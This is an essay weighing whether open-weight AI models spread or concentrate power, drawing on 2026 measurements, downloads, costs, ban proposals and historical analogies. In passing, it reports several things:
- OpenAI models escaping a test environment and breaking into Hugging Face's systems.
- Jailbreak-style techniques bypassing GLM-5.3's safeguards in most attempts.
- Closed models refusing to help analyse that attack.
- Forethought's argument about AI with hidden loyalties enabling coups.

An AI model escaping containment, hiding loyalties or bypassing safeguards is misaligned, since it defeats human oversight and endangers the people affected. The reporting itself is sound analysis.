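Free software gave programmers more than this, since anyone with the source code of Linux can rebuild it on an ordinary computer. Someone with the complete recipe for a leading AI model would still need the chips to train it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, puts the cost of training a new version of such a model in the billions of dollars.

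*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Users can therefore keep a published version permanently, but the developer decides whether to release another. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

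### Who expects to gain

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, makes the boldest claim about states in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay for the Journal of Democracy. He imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans go to a company that may have to hand them to a government, and a spy or a rogue employee could steal them, whereas if she runs a model on her own laptop, they stay there. She also doesn't need a credit card, a requirement that excludes many people from paid services. Gladstein writes that open-weight models "move power from corporations to the public".

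The privacy argument is sound because a private model, like encryption, helps people avoid being watched even if they can't match the organisation watching them. A private model would also keep working during an internet shutdown like Iran's. But Gladstein overstates the case when he writes that nobody can stop people from downloading a model from a site such as Hugging Face, the main library of open models. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, although other sites there carry many of the same models.

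A government can also download any model a dissident can, and run it on far more machines, so she may gain a great deal and still fall further behind the government. Gladstein answers that activists have no choice, because nobody can fight "a computerized tyrant with a typewriter". That is a good reason for activists to use AI, but it implies only that they would be even weaker without it, not that they will end up stronger than before.

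Konwinski is more concerned about researchers. He argues that a few private companies increasingly decide who can work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could have secretly worsened its models' answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision. He does not want openness at any cost. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with its own chips, and concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets.

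He takes hope from the internet, whose inventors kept its basic protocols open to everyone. Open protocols let people build what they liked, but a handful of platforms still came to dominate what they built.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 24 July, argues that competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It also argues that organisations should be able to adapt a model, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier. Under this argument, mainly companies, universities and public bodies would gain control. The letter began with 25 signatories and gained more than a hundred others.

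Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the best examples of small groups gaining control. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. These models are modest, and their owners don't need them to compete with anyone.

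### The case against

In a 2024 article in Nature, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker (the president of Signal) and Sarah Myers West argued that "open" AI systems depend on a few large firms. Someone who freely adapts Meta's model may still have to rent computers from Amazon and use development tools created at Meta or Google. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, repeats their charge of "open washing", in which companies use the language of open source to seem more ethical than they are. But he thinks partly open models are valuable because firms outside the leading group can learn from them and sometimes catch up. The success of Chinese developers suggests that other firms can do this, though it does not help individuals much.

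Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued in July 2026 that if open weights became dominant, states would end up providing AI. The economic argument is that when anyone can copy a model for free, its developer can't easily recover billions of dollars by selling access to it, so eventually only governments may be willing to pay for new models. But some companies make money from open models in other ways. Nvidia benefits when people run any model on its chips, and Amazon can rent out the machines. Businesses have paid for work on Linux for similar reasons for decades, but no version of Linux cost billions of dollars to produce, so it is fairly weak evidence that companies would keep funding open models.

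Anthropic's objection is about misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 can find software flaws and build complete attacks on them without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The developer of a closed model can block a user or repair a safeguard, but nobody can do this for copies that people have already downloaded. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

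Anthropic sells a competing product, but others have found similar abilities. The research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had been published but had not yet reached users. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, is one of the strongest supporters of open weights.

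Open models may still shift power, even given this evidence. If a person with $1,000 can attack a browser with more than 200 million users, power has moved to individuals, though not the ones Gladstein has in mind. Freeh made the same kind of forecast about encryption, and the strongest form of it proved wrong, partly because the police found other ways to get access. Software makers may be able to respond to attacks like the one on the browser by releasing fixes faster.

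Closed models can also refuse to help when users need them. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines.

### Who makes money from each position

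Axios noted that how a company earns its money helps predict what it says about open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more models are in use, and Gladstein writes that it has also acquired Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the letter, rent out computers. Konwinski's companies, Databricks and Perplexity, also signed, and both can build on models that other firms paid to train. Anthropic, by contrast, earns its revenue from closed models and is preparing to go public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known critic of openly releasing the most powerful models.

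None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a leading closed model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed within days. Signing required little of them, because the signatories ask the government to avoid restrictions but do not ask any company to publish its weights. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models.

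Chinese developers have their own reasons to favour open models. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, who list "diffusion of power" among the benefits of open weights and hope they will spread AI beyond a few powerful countries and labs. A company trying to catch up with American rivals would want that outcome. These interests make independent measurements more useful than the companies' own accounts, though having an interest doesn't make a company's argument wrong.

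### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

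Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as a closed model from December 2025. In October, Barry measured hacking ability for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and compared tests that have public questions with tests that have secret ones.

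| What was measured | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- |
| Best open-weight model overall (Raschka, December 2026) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo (Raschka, December 2026) | 177 days |
| Average since January (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking (Barry, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

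The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, perhaps because developers tune them to the public tests. All these figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka acknowledges that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the models the public can download are probably further behind those the leading companies can use than the figures suggest.

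The effect of a lag on relative power depends on how fast the technology improves. METR, an evaluation group, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimated from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If both numbers stayed the same, users of open models would gain new abilities every month but never catch up. However, Mozilla also estimated that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, and if that continued, the gap would close.

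The gap doesn't matter for many uses. A model that can draft a protest leaflet in 2026 will still be able to draft one in 2030, however good other models are by then. The gap matters most when people compete, such as when they attack and defend software or try to win customers who want the best model.

### Who uses them

The share of AI use that goes to open models depends heavily on who is counting.

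In a 2026 survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in finished products. About a quarter of the developers complained of computing costs, and similar shares mentioned security and compliance, maintenance, and difficulty deploying the models.

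Usage data favour closed models more. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Price can explain why their share of revenue is higher than their share of usage. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites estimates that open models cost 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. If open models do a fifth of the work at a fifth of the price, they earn $4 for every $80 that closed models earn, or just under 5% of total revenue.

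Open models have become more popular since then, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But Longpre and colleagues had earlier decided against using OpenRouter's figures, because its users are a limited group and the figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

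Cheaper models give customers more power relative to firms, because a customer with a good alternative is harder to overcharge. Someone who uses an open model through OpenRouter loses the privacy that Gladstein values, because another company's computers process the request. They can still switch to a different host for the same model if they dislike the price or the rules.

### Whose models people download

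Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine researchers worked for Hugging Face, which gave them records that outsiders can't see. They counted each user at most once a day. For many comparisons, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using.

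They used two measures of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares also used to score web hosting companies, mostly reflects the shares of the largest developers. The Gini coefficient compares the shares of all developers, and runs from 0 when they are equal to nearly 1 when one developer has everything. The two measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows.

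| Market | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four companies with 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| The same four with 24% each, and 96 hobbyists sharing the other 4% | 0.23 | 0.92 |

When the hobbyists arrive, the leaders lose a little of their share, so the first measure falls slightly. The second rises sharply, because there are now many very small developers to compare with the leaders. Neither measure alone shows whether newcomers have gained power.

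Both had fallen in the open-model data by early 2024 and began to rise again in 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights, and thousands of people adapted it to particular artistic styles. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. But much of what individuals publish is adapted from companies' models, so they depend on companies to keep releasing new ones.

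The renewed concentration came from China. Two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, had 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Chinese developers together had 17.1%, passing American developers, who had 15.8%, for the first time. More than half of the downloads went to individuals and online groups that the researchers did not assign to a country, so the lead over the United States is less decisive than it sounds. But the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese, and the best American one was about three months behind it.

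Openness itself has declined. Models whose training data people could obtain made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Even heavily compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, as much memory as 44 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each word, which makes them faster, but the computer still has to store the rest.

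Smaller models run on cheaper machines but are less capable. By Mozilla's count, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. The best open model overall was three points behind the best closed one. Gladstein accepts that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants that activists need.

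The gap for home users is therefore longer than the 93 days between the best models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. Most people download very small models. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Longpre and colleagues see a growing divide between a minority with powerful machines and developers with ordinary ones.

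Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chips are a bottleneck in the same way as radio transmitters, except that anyone with the money can rent chips by the hour.

### The forecast of 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to approved researchers, and within days someone leaked the weights publicly. That May, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo wrote in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (2023) that open models would "wrest power from the large tech corporations". Hobbyists were already adapting Llama on mid-priced laptops in a few hours, and Schneier and Waldo thought the results were nearly as good as those of the huge models. They expected smaller models to be good enough for many purposes,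 and a wider range of people to shape the technology.

| Test | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Spread | Yes among developers, though the most popular chatbots are closed |
| Capability | Yes for adapting small models at home, but the best open models need servers |
| Power relative to states | Not what the forecast promised |
| Power relative to firms | Some gain, since developers have cheap alternatives and can change host, but large companies train the best models |
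| Durability after about twenty years | Not due until 2043 |

The forecast has partly come true so far. Schneier and Waldo were right that many people would customise models and that companies could not take back what they had released. They wrongly expected a community of volunteers to overtake the large firms, as programmers had done with Linux, but the leading open models of 2026 came from the companies Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon. Microsoft, Google and Meta, which they considered unprepared, have all since signed a letter in favour of open weights.

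## What does the record imply for claims about open AI models?

No one can make a final judgement on Schneier and Waldo's forecast until 2043, but open models share features with earlier technologies whose results are already known. No earlier technology matches open models in every respect, so the comparison works best one feature at a time.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Open-weight models | Closest earlier case |
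| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Free software |
| Cost of use | Low for small models, but the best need servers | Computers around 1980, when people could buy a small one or rent time on a mainframe |
| Scarce input | Chips, data and the money for the next training run | Programmes on network radio |
| Whether anyone can withdraw access | Nobody can recall a published version, but its developer can stop publishing new ones | Free software for old versions, network radio for new ones |
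| Reach of the law | Developers and hosts are easy to reach, people with copies are not | Bitcoin |
| Gain to large organisations | Large, since they have more chips and more records to search | Computers in local government |

Even the largest models are easy to copy. The compressed version of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

The least encouraging sign for decentralisation is that very few organisations can train a good open model, although anyone can adapt one. Radio was similar, in that few stations could match the networks' programmes. Chinmayi Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that countries using Chinese models depend less on the weights they have than on the next release. She compares this with the telecoms company Huawei, whose power came from being the supplier customers had to return to. In 2006 Ethiopia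 accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a phone network with another Chinese company, ZTE. It later had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

Users of open models can change supplier more easily than Ethiopia could, or than NBC's affiliates, which had signed five-year contracts. Sharma describes the dependence as shallow so far, and notes that Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese models as a base.

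Judging by these features alone, people will probably keep the abilities open models already give them, as programmers kept Linux, but probably won't gain much power relative to large organisations.

### When one person has a large staff

Some people think AI will break this pattern because it can do whole jobs. A small group might then have its own lawyer, programmer and translator, which only large organisations could afford before. In *Will the AI revolution be democratized?* (2026), Jerry Davis imagines plumbers and coffee shop owners in Detroit describing the software they need to an AI tool and staying self-employed.

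Whether open AI models narrow the gap between small groups and large institutions depends on how AI labour is distributed. Suppose a campaign group has five staff and a ministry has 5,000, and AI adds the equivalent of 100 workers to the group.

| What the ministry gets | Group's workforce | Ministry's workforce | Ministry's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI for either side | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 times |
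| The same 100 extra workers | 105 | 5,100 | 49 times |
| The same 20 extra workers per employee | 105 | 105,000 | 1,000 times |
| Extra workers in proportion to a budget 10,000 times as large | 105 | 1,005,000 | About 9,600 times |

The second row is roughly right for tasks where extra help soon stops being useful. A tenant fighting an eviction needs one good legal argument, and a thousandth AI lawyer adds almost nothing to the landlord's case. The last row is more accurate for hacking or advertising, where more attempts bring more success.

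Davis's evidence is mixed. The tool he has in mind, Claude Code, runs on a closed model whose owner relies on investment from Google and Amazon. He also points out that Linux spread everywhere while the largest technology companies kept growing. Seven of them made up 12.5% of the value of the S&P 500 share index in 2016 and make up about a third now. Share prices measure expected profits, not power, but they are not evidence that free software weakened these companies.

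### When rulers need fewer people

AI could also break the pattern by making power more concentrated. Every government so far has needed soldiers, police and officials who were willing to carry out its orders, and AI could do some of their work. In January 2011 the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against protesters, and President Mubarak fell within two weeks.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty and sell them to an army. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen even in established democracies.

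*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI would increase what a state can do but make its leaders depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Officials might keep signing orders while the AI systems determined their options. A ruler would still need somebody's cooperation, but a handful of suppliers is easier to bribe or threaten than an army of 100,000.

The argument also has an economic version. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, suggests that a government that raised most of its money from AI companies would have little reason to look after its citizens. It compares such a government to oil states like Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on subsidies and public jobs. They are better evidence that citizens may have little say in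 politics when the state does not need their taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one, so the effect probably depends on a country's existing institutions.

The best measurements of AI's effect on a government's power concern facial recognition, an older kind of AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied its use by local governments in China. According to MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the economists matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts, and found that purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after unrest. Some weather makes protest more likely, so they used it to test whether the purchases worked. The same weather led to less unrest in places that had invested heavily in the technology than elsewhere. Companies that won the contracts went on to develop more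 new software, so repression also helped the industry that supplied the technology.

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate the effect on unrest precisely. They also drew their data on unrest from news reports, which may miss more protests where control is tightest. Still, their study is better evidence than a few well-known cases, and it shows a state gaining from AI.

Later work suggests that states are automating surveillance and censorship. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists automated decisions with no human involved as one feature shared by face-recognition networks, automatic censorship and crime prediction. In 2011, Chinese censors still mostly read posts by hand. Democracies use such systems too. Tech Policy Press describes case studies that include facial recognition vans used by 13 British police forces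 and a system for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam. Amsterdam abandoned its system after a trial produced biased results, a step that few citizens of an autocracy could have made their government take.

Open weights could help concentrate power or spread it. A ruler who downloads a model does not need a supplier who might refuse to help. But wide access makes it harder for one group to have the only capable systems, so Forethought recommends sharing them among several parties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold those in charge to account.

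### Could a government enforce a ban?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, 2026) asked in November what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Such a ban would be much harder to carry out than the withdrawal of a closed model, which can take just one government directive to one company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide.

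An open model is easiest to control before release, through its developer. In October, China proposed export rules that would cover 23 AI technologies. Xie and Huang (2026) explain in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that open-source releases would get licences almost automatically and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have already registered and received permission to publish, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). So China has a way to stop releases but plans to allow most of them. An American ban could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

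The United States has not gone that far. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October it had not put the developers of Chinese open models on the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models. The list restricts American companies' dealings with foreign organisations. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One, for example, requires DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

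She also thinks a ban on downloads may be unlawful. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the American constitution's guarantee of free speech covers source code. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, points out that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, because nobody can read a trillion numbers the way people read source code.

Tracing copies would be the hardest part of enforcing a ban on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The United States is spending about $5 billion to remove Huawei equipment from its phone networks, even though that equipment stays where it was installed. American officials accept that they cannot realistically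 remove models that people already run on their own machines, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks whether a ban would cover a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a version of it hosted in Europe.

He also points out, as an employee of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, that the US government considered prohibiting strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, and banned neither. But earlier attempts at control still had some effect. Export rules kept strong encryption out of most software sold abroad, and China's crackdown drove out its Bitcoin miners, though neither stopped determined users. Radio licensing worked much better because a transmitter reveals its position whenever it broadcasts, whereas a laptop running a model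 gives off no such signal.

A ban on open weights would probably work like the encryption rules, in that companies with lawyers would obey it while criminals kept their copies. It could affect many start-ups, since nearly half of the start-up founders in a survey that Schnapper-Casteras cites used open models in their products.

Those copies would go out of date, though. If the length of task that closed models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, the rate Mozilla estimated, it would grow about 4.5 times in the year after a ban, while the limit for a model saved on the day of the ban would stay the same. A ban could therefore work gradually, but only if it stopped new releases everywhere, which would require at least China and the United States to agree. Governments could restrict chips instead, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes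 that American limits on chip sales reduced the computing power of Chinese companies without stopping DeepSeek.

Heavy-handed control can also make open models more popular. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June damaged users' trust, according to an article in Lawfare, and the American defence contractor Palantir then urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

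### A worked update

Readers can use Bayes' rule to combine the historical record with the special features of AI. Suppose the claim is that open models will give ordinary people a lasting gain in power relative to large organisations. An illustrative base rate is 25%, which lies between the tally's 11% for outright gains and 56% for partial ones.

1. A probability of 25% means one chance in favour for every three against, so the odds are 1:3.
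2. Suppose the new evidence is that the best open model is only about three months behind the best closed one. If someone would expect to see this 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true.
3. Multiplying the odds by two gives 2:3.
4. Two chances out of five is 40%.

The result depends about equally on the starting point and on the strength of the evidence.

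| Base rate | Evidence halves the odds | Evidence doubles the odds | Evidence quadruples the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 6% | 20% | 33% |
| 25% | 14% | 40% | 57% |
| 56% | 38% | 71% | 83% |

The huge number of downloads of open models adds little to the evidence that they are close behind, because people download them largely because they are good. Doubling the odds for each fact gives 57%, but counts much of the same evidence twice. Cheap copying should not raise the odds at all, because free software and web pages were just as cheap to copy, and the base rate already includes them.

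Only evidence that the earlier cases lacked can justify moving away from the base rate. The possibility that AI will replace soldiers and officials is evidence of this kind, and it makes decentralisation less likely. If it halves the odds, the estimate falls from 40% back to 25%. Reasonable people could therefore end up well above or below the base rate, depending mainly on how soon they expect AI to do those jobs.

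### Forecasts that someone could score

Like many of the forecasts about the telephone, the claim that "open models will decentralise power" does not say who will lose power or by when. Each forecast below covers one of the five tests. The thresholds are judgement calls, but anyone can check whether they are met.

| Test | Forecast | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | By the end of 2030, at least 10% of American adults will use an AI model on their own device every week, not counting models that the device's maker controls | A representative national survey |
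| Capability | At the end of 2030, a model that runs on a computer costing less than $3,000 in 2026 money will match the best public closed model of a year earlier | Epoch AI's comparisons, or similar ones |
| Power relative to firms | In 2035, the three companies that earn most from selling access to AI models will together receive less than half of the money spent on it worldwide | Company accounts and market estimates |
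| Power relative to states | In 2035, at least a quarter of the countries that Freedom House rated not free in 2026 will have a better rating, and will have held it for three years | Freedom House's annual internet report |
| Durability | At the end of 2035, the best open-weight model will be no more than six months behind the best public closed one, and private individuals in the United States will still be free to download it | Raschka's method, and American law |

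The exclusion in the first forecast matters because a phone with a built-in assistant gives its owner access to a model but no control over it. The third forecast measures firms' power directly, which matters because open models could win most of the market while three cloud companies still received most of the revenue from running them.

The forecast about states is the weakest, because a revolution over food prices would make it come true even if AI played no part, and because Freedom House may stop covering some of the countries. A scorer could partly deal with the first problem by checking whether ratings improved more where people used open models most. Anyone who adopts these forecasts should also give a probability for each.

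Claims about open models depend on different forecasts. Gladstein's claims about dissidents depend on the fourth, and the letter that Nvidia promoted depends on the third. If the forecasts about spread and capability come true but those about firms and states fail, the outcome will be the same as for the personal computer.

### Why the record does not make the case for restriction

Even if most forecasts of decentralisation were too hopeful, that alone would not justify restricting open models. The record shows whether openness delivered what its supporters promised, but a government has to compare openness with restriction. Suppose the chance of a broad gain for ordinary people is 40% with open weights and 20% under a ban. The forecast that openness will decentralise power would then probably be wrong, but a ban would still halve the chance of that gain.

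Past restrictions did little to give ordinary people more power. Press licensing in England and radio licensing in the United States mostly favoured established printers and broadcasters. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* similarly describes the current dispute over open AI models as partly about whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest AI companies.

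The case for restricting open models has to rest on harm, which matters whether or not the forecasts of decentralisation came true. There is evidence of harm. The House Homeland Security Committee's report says that someone can strip the safeguards from the most capable Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. It also cites reports that whoever broke into several South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

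Judging models by the harm they can do also allows options between a ban and no rules. Even Amodei has called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", SiliconANGLE reports, and he says Anthropic has never sought a ban. He supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes releasing models in stages according to their risk.

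The record weakens one argument for openness. Someone may accept a serious risk of misuse because they expect open models to free people from governments and large companies. Earlier technologies have seldom done this, so anyone who argues this way should give the expected gain less weight and rely more on benefits that people already have, such as privacy, lower prices and software that works offline. Supporters of restriction also rely on a forecast about power, since they expect the companies and governments that keep the best models not to abuse them.
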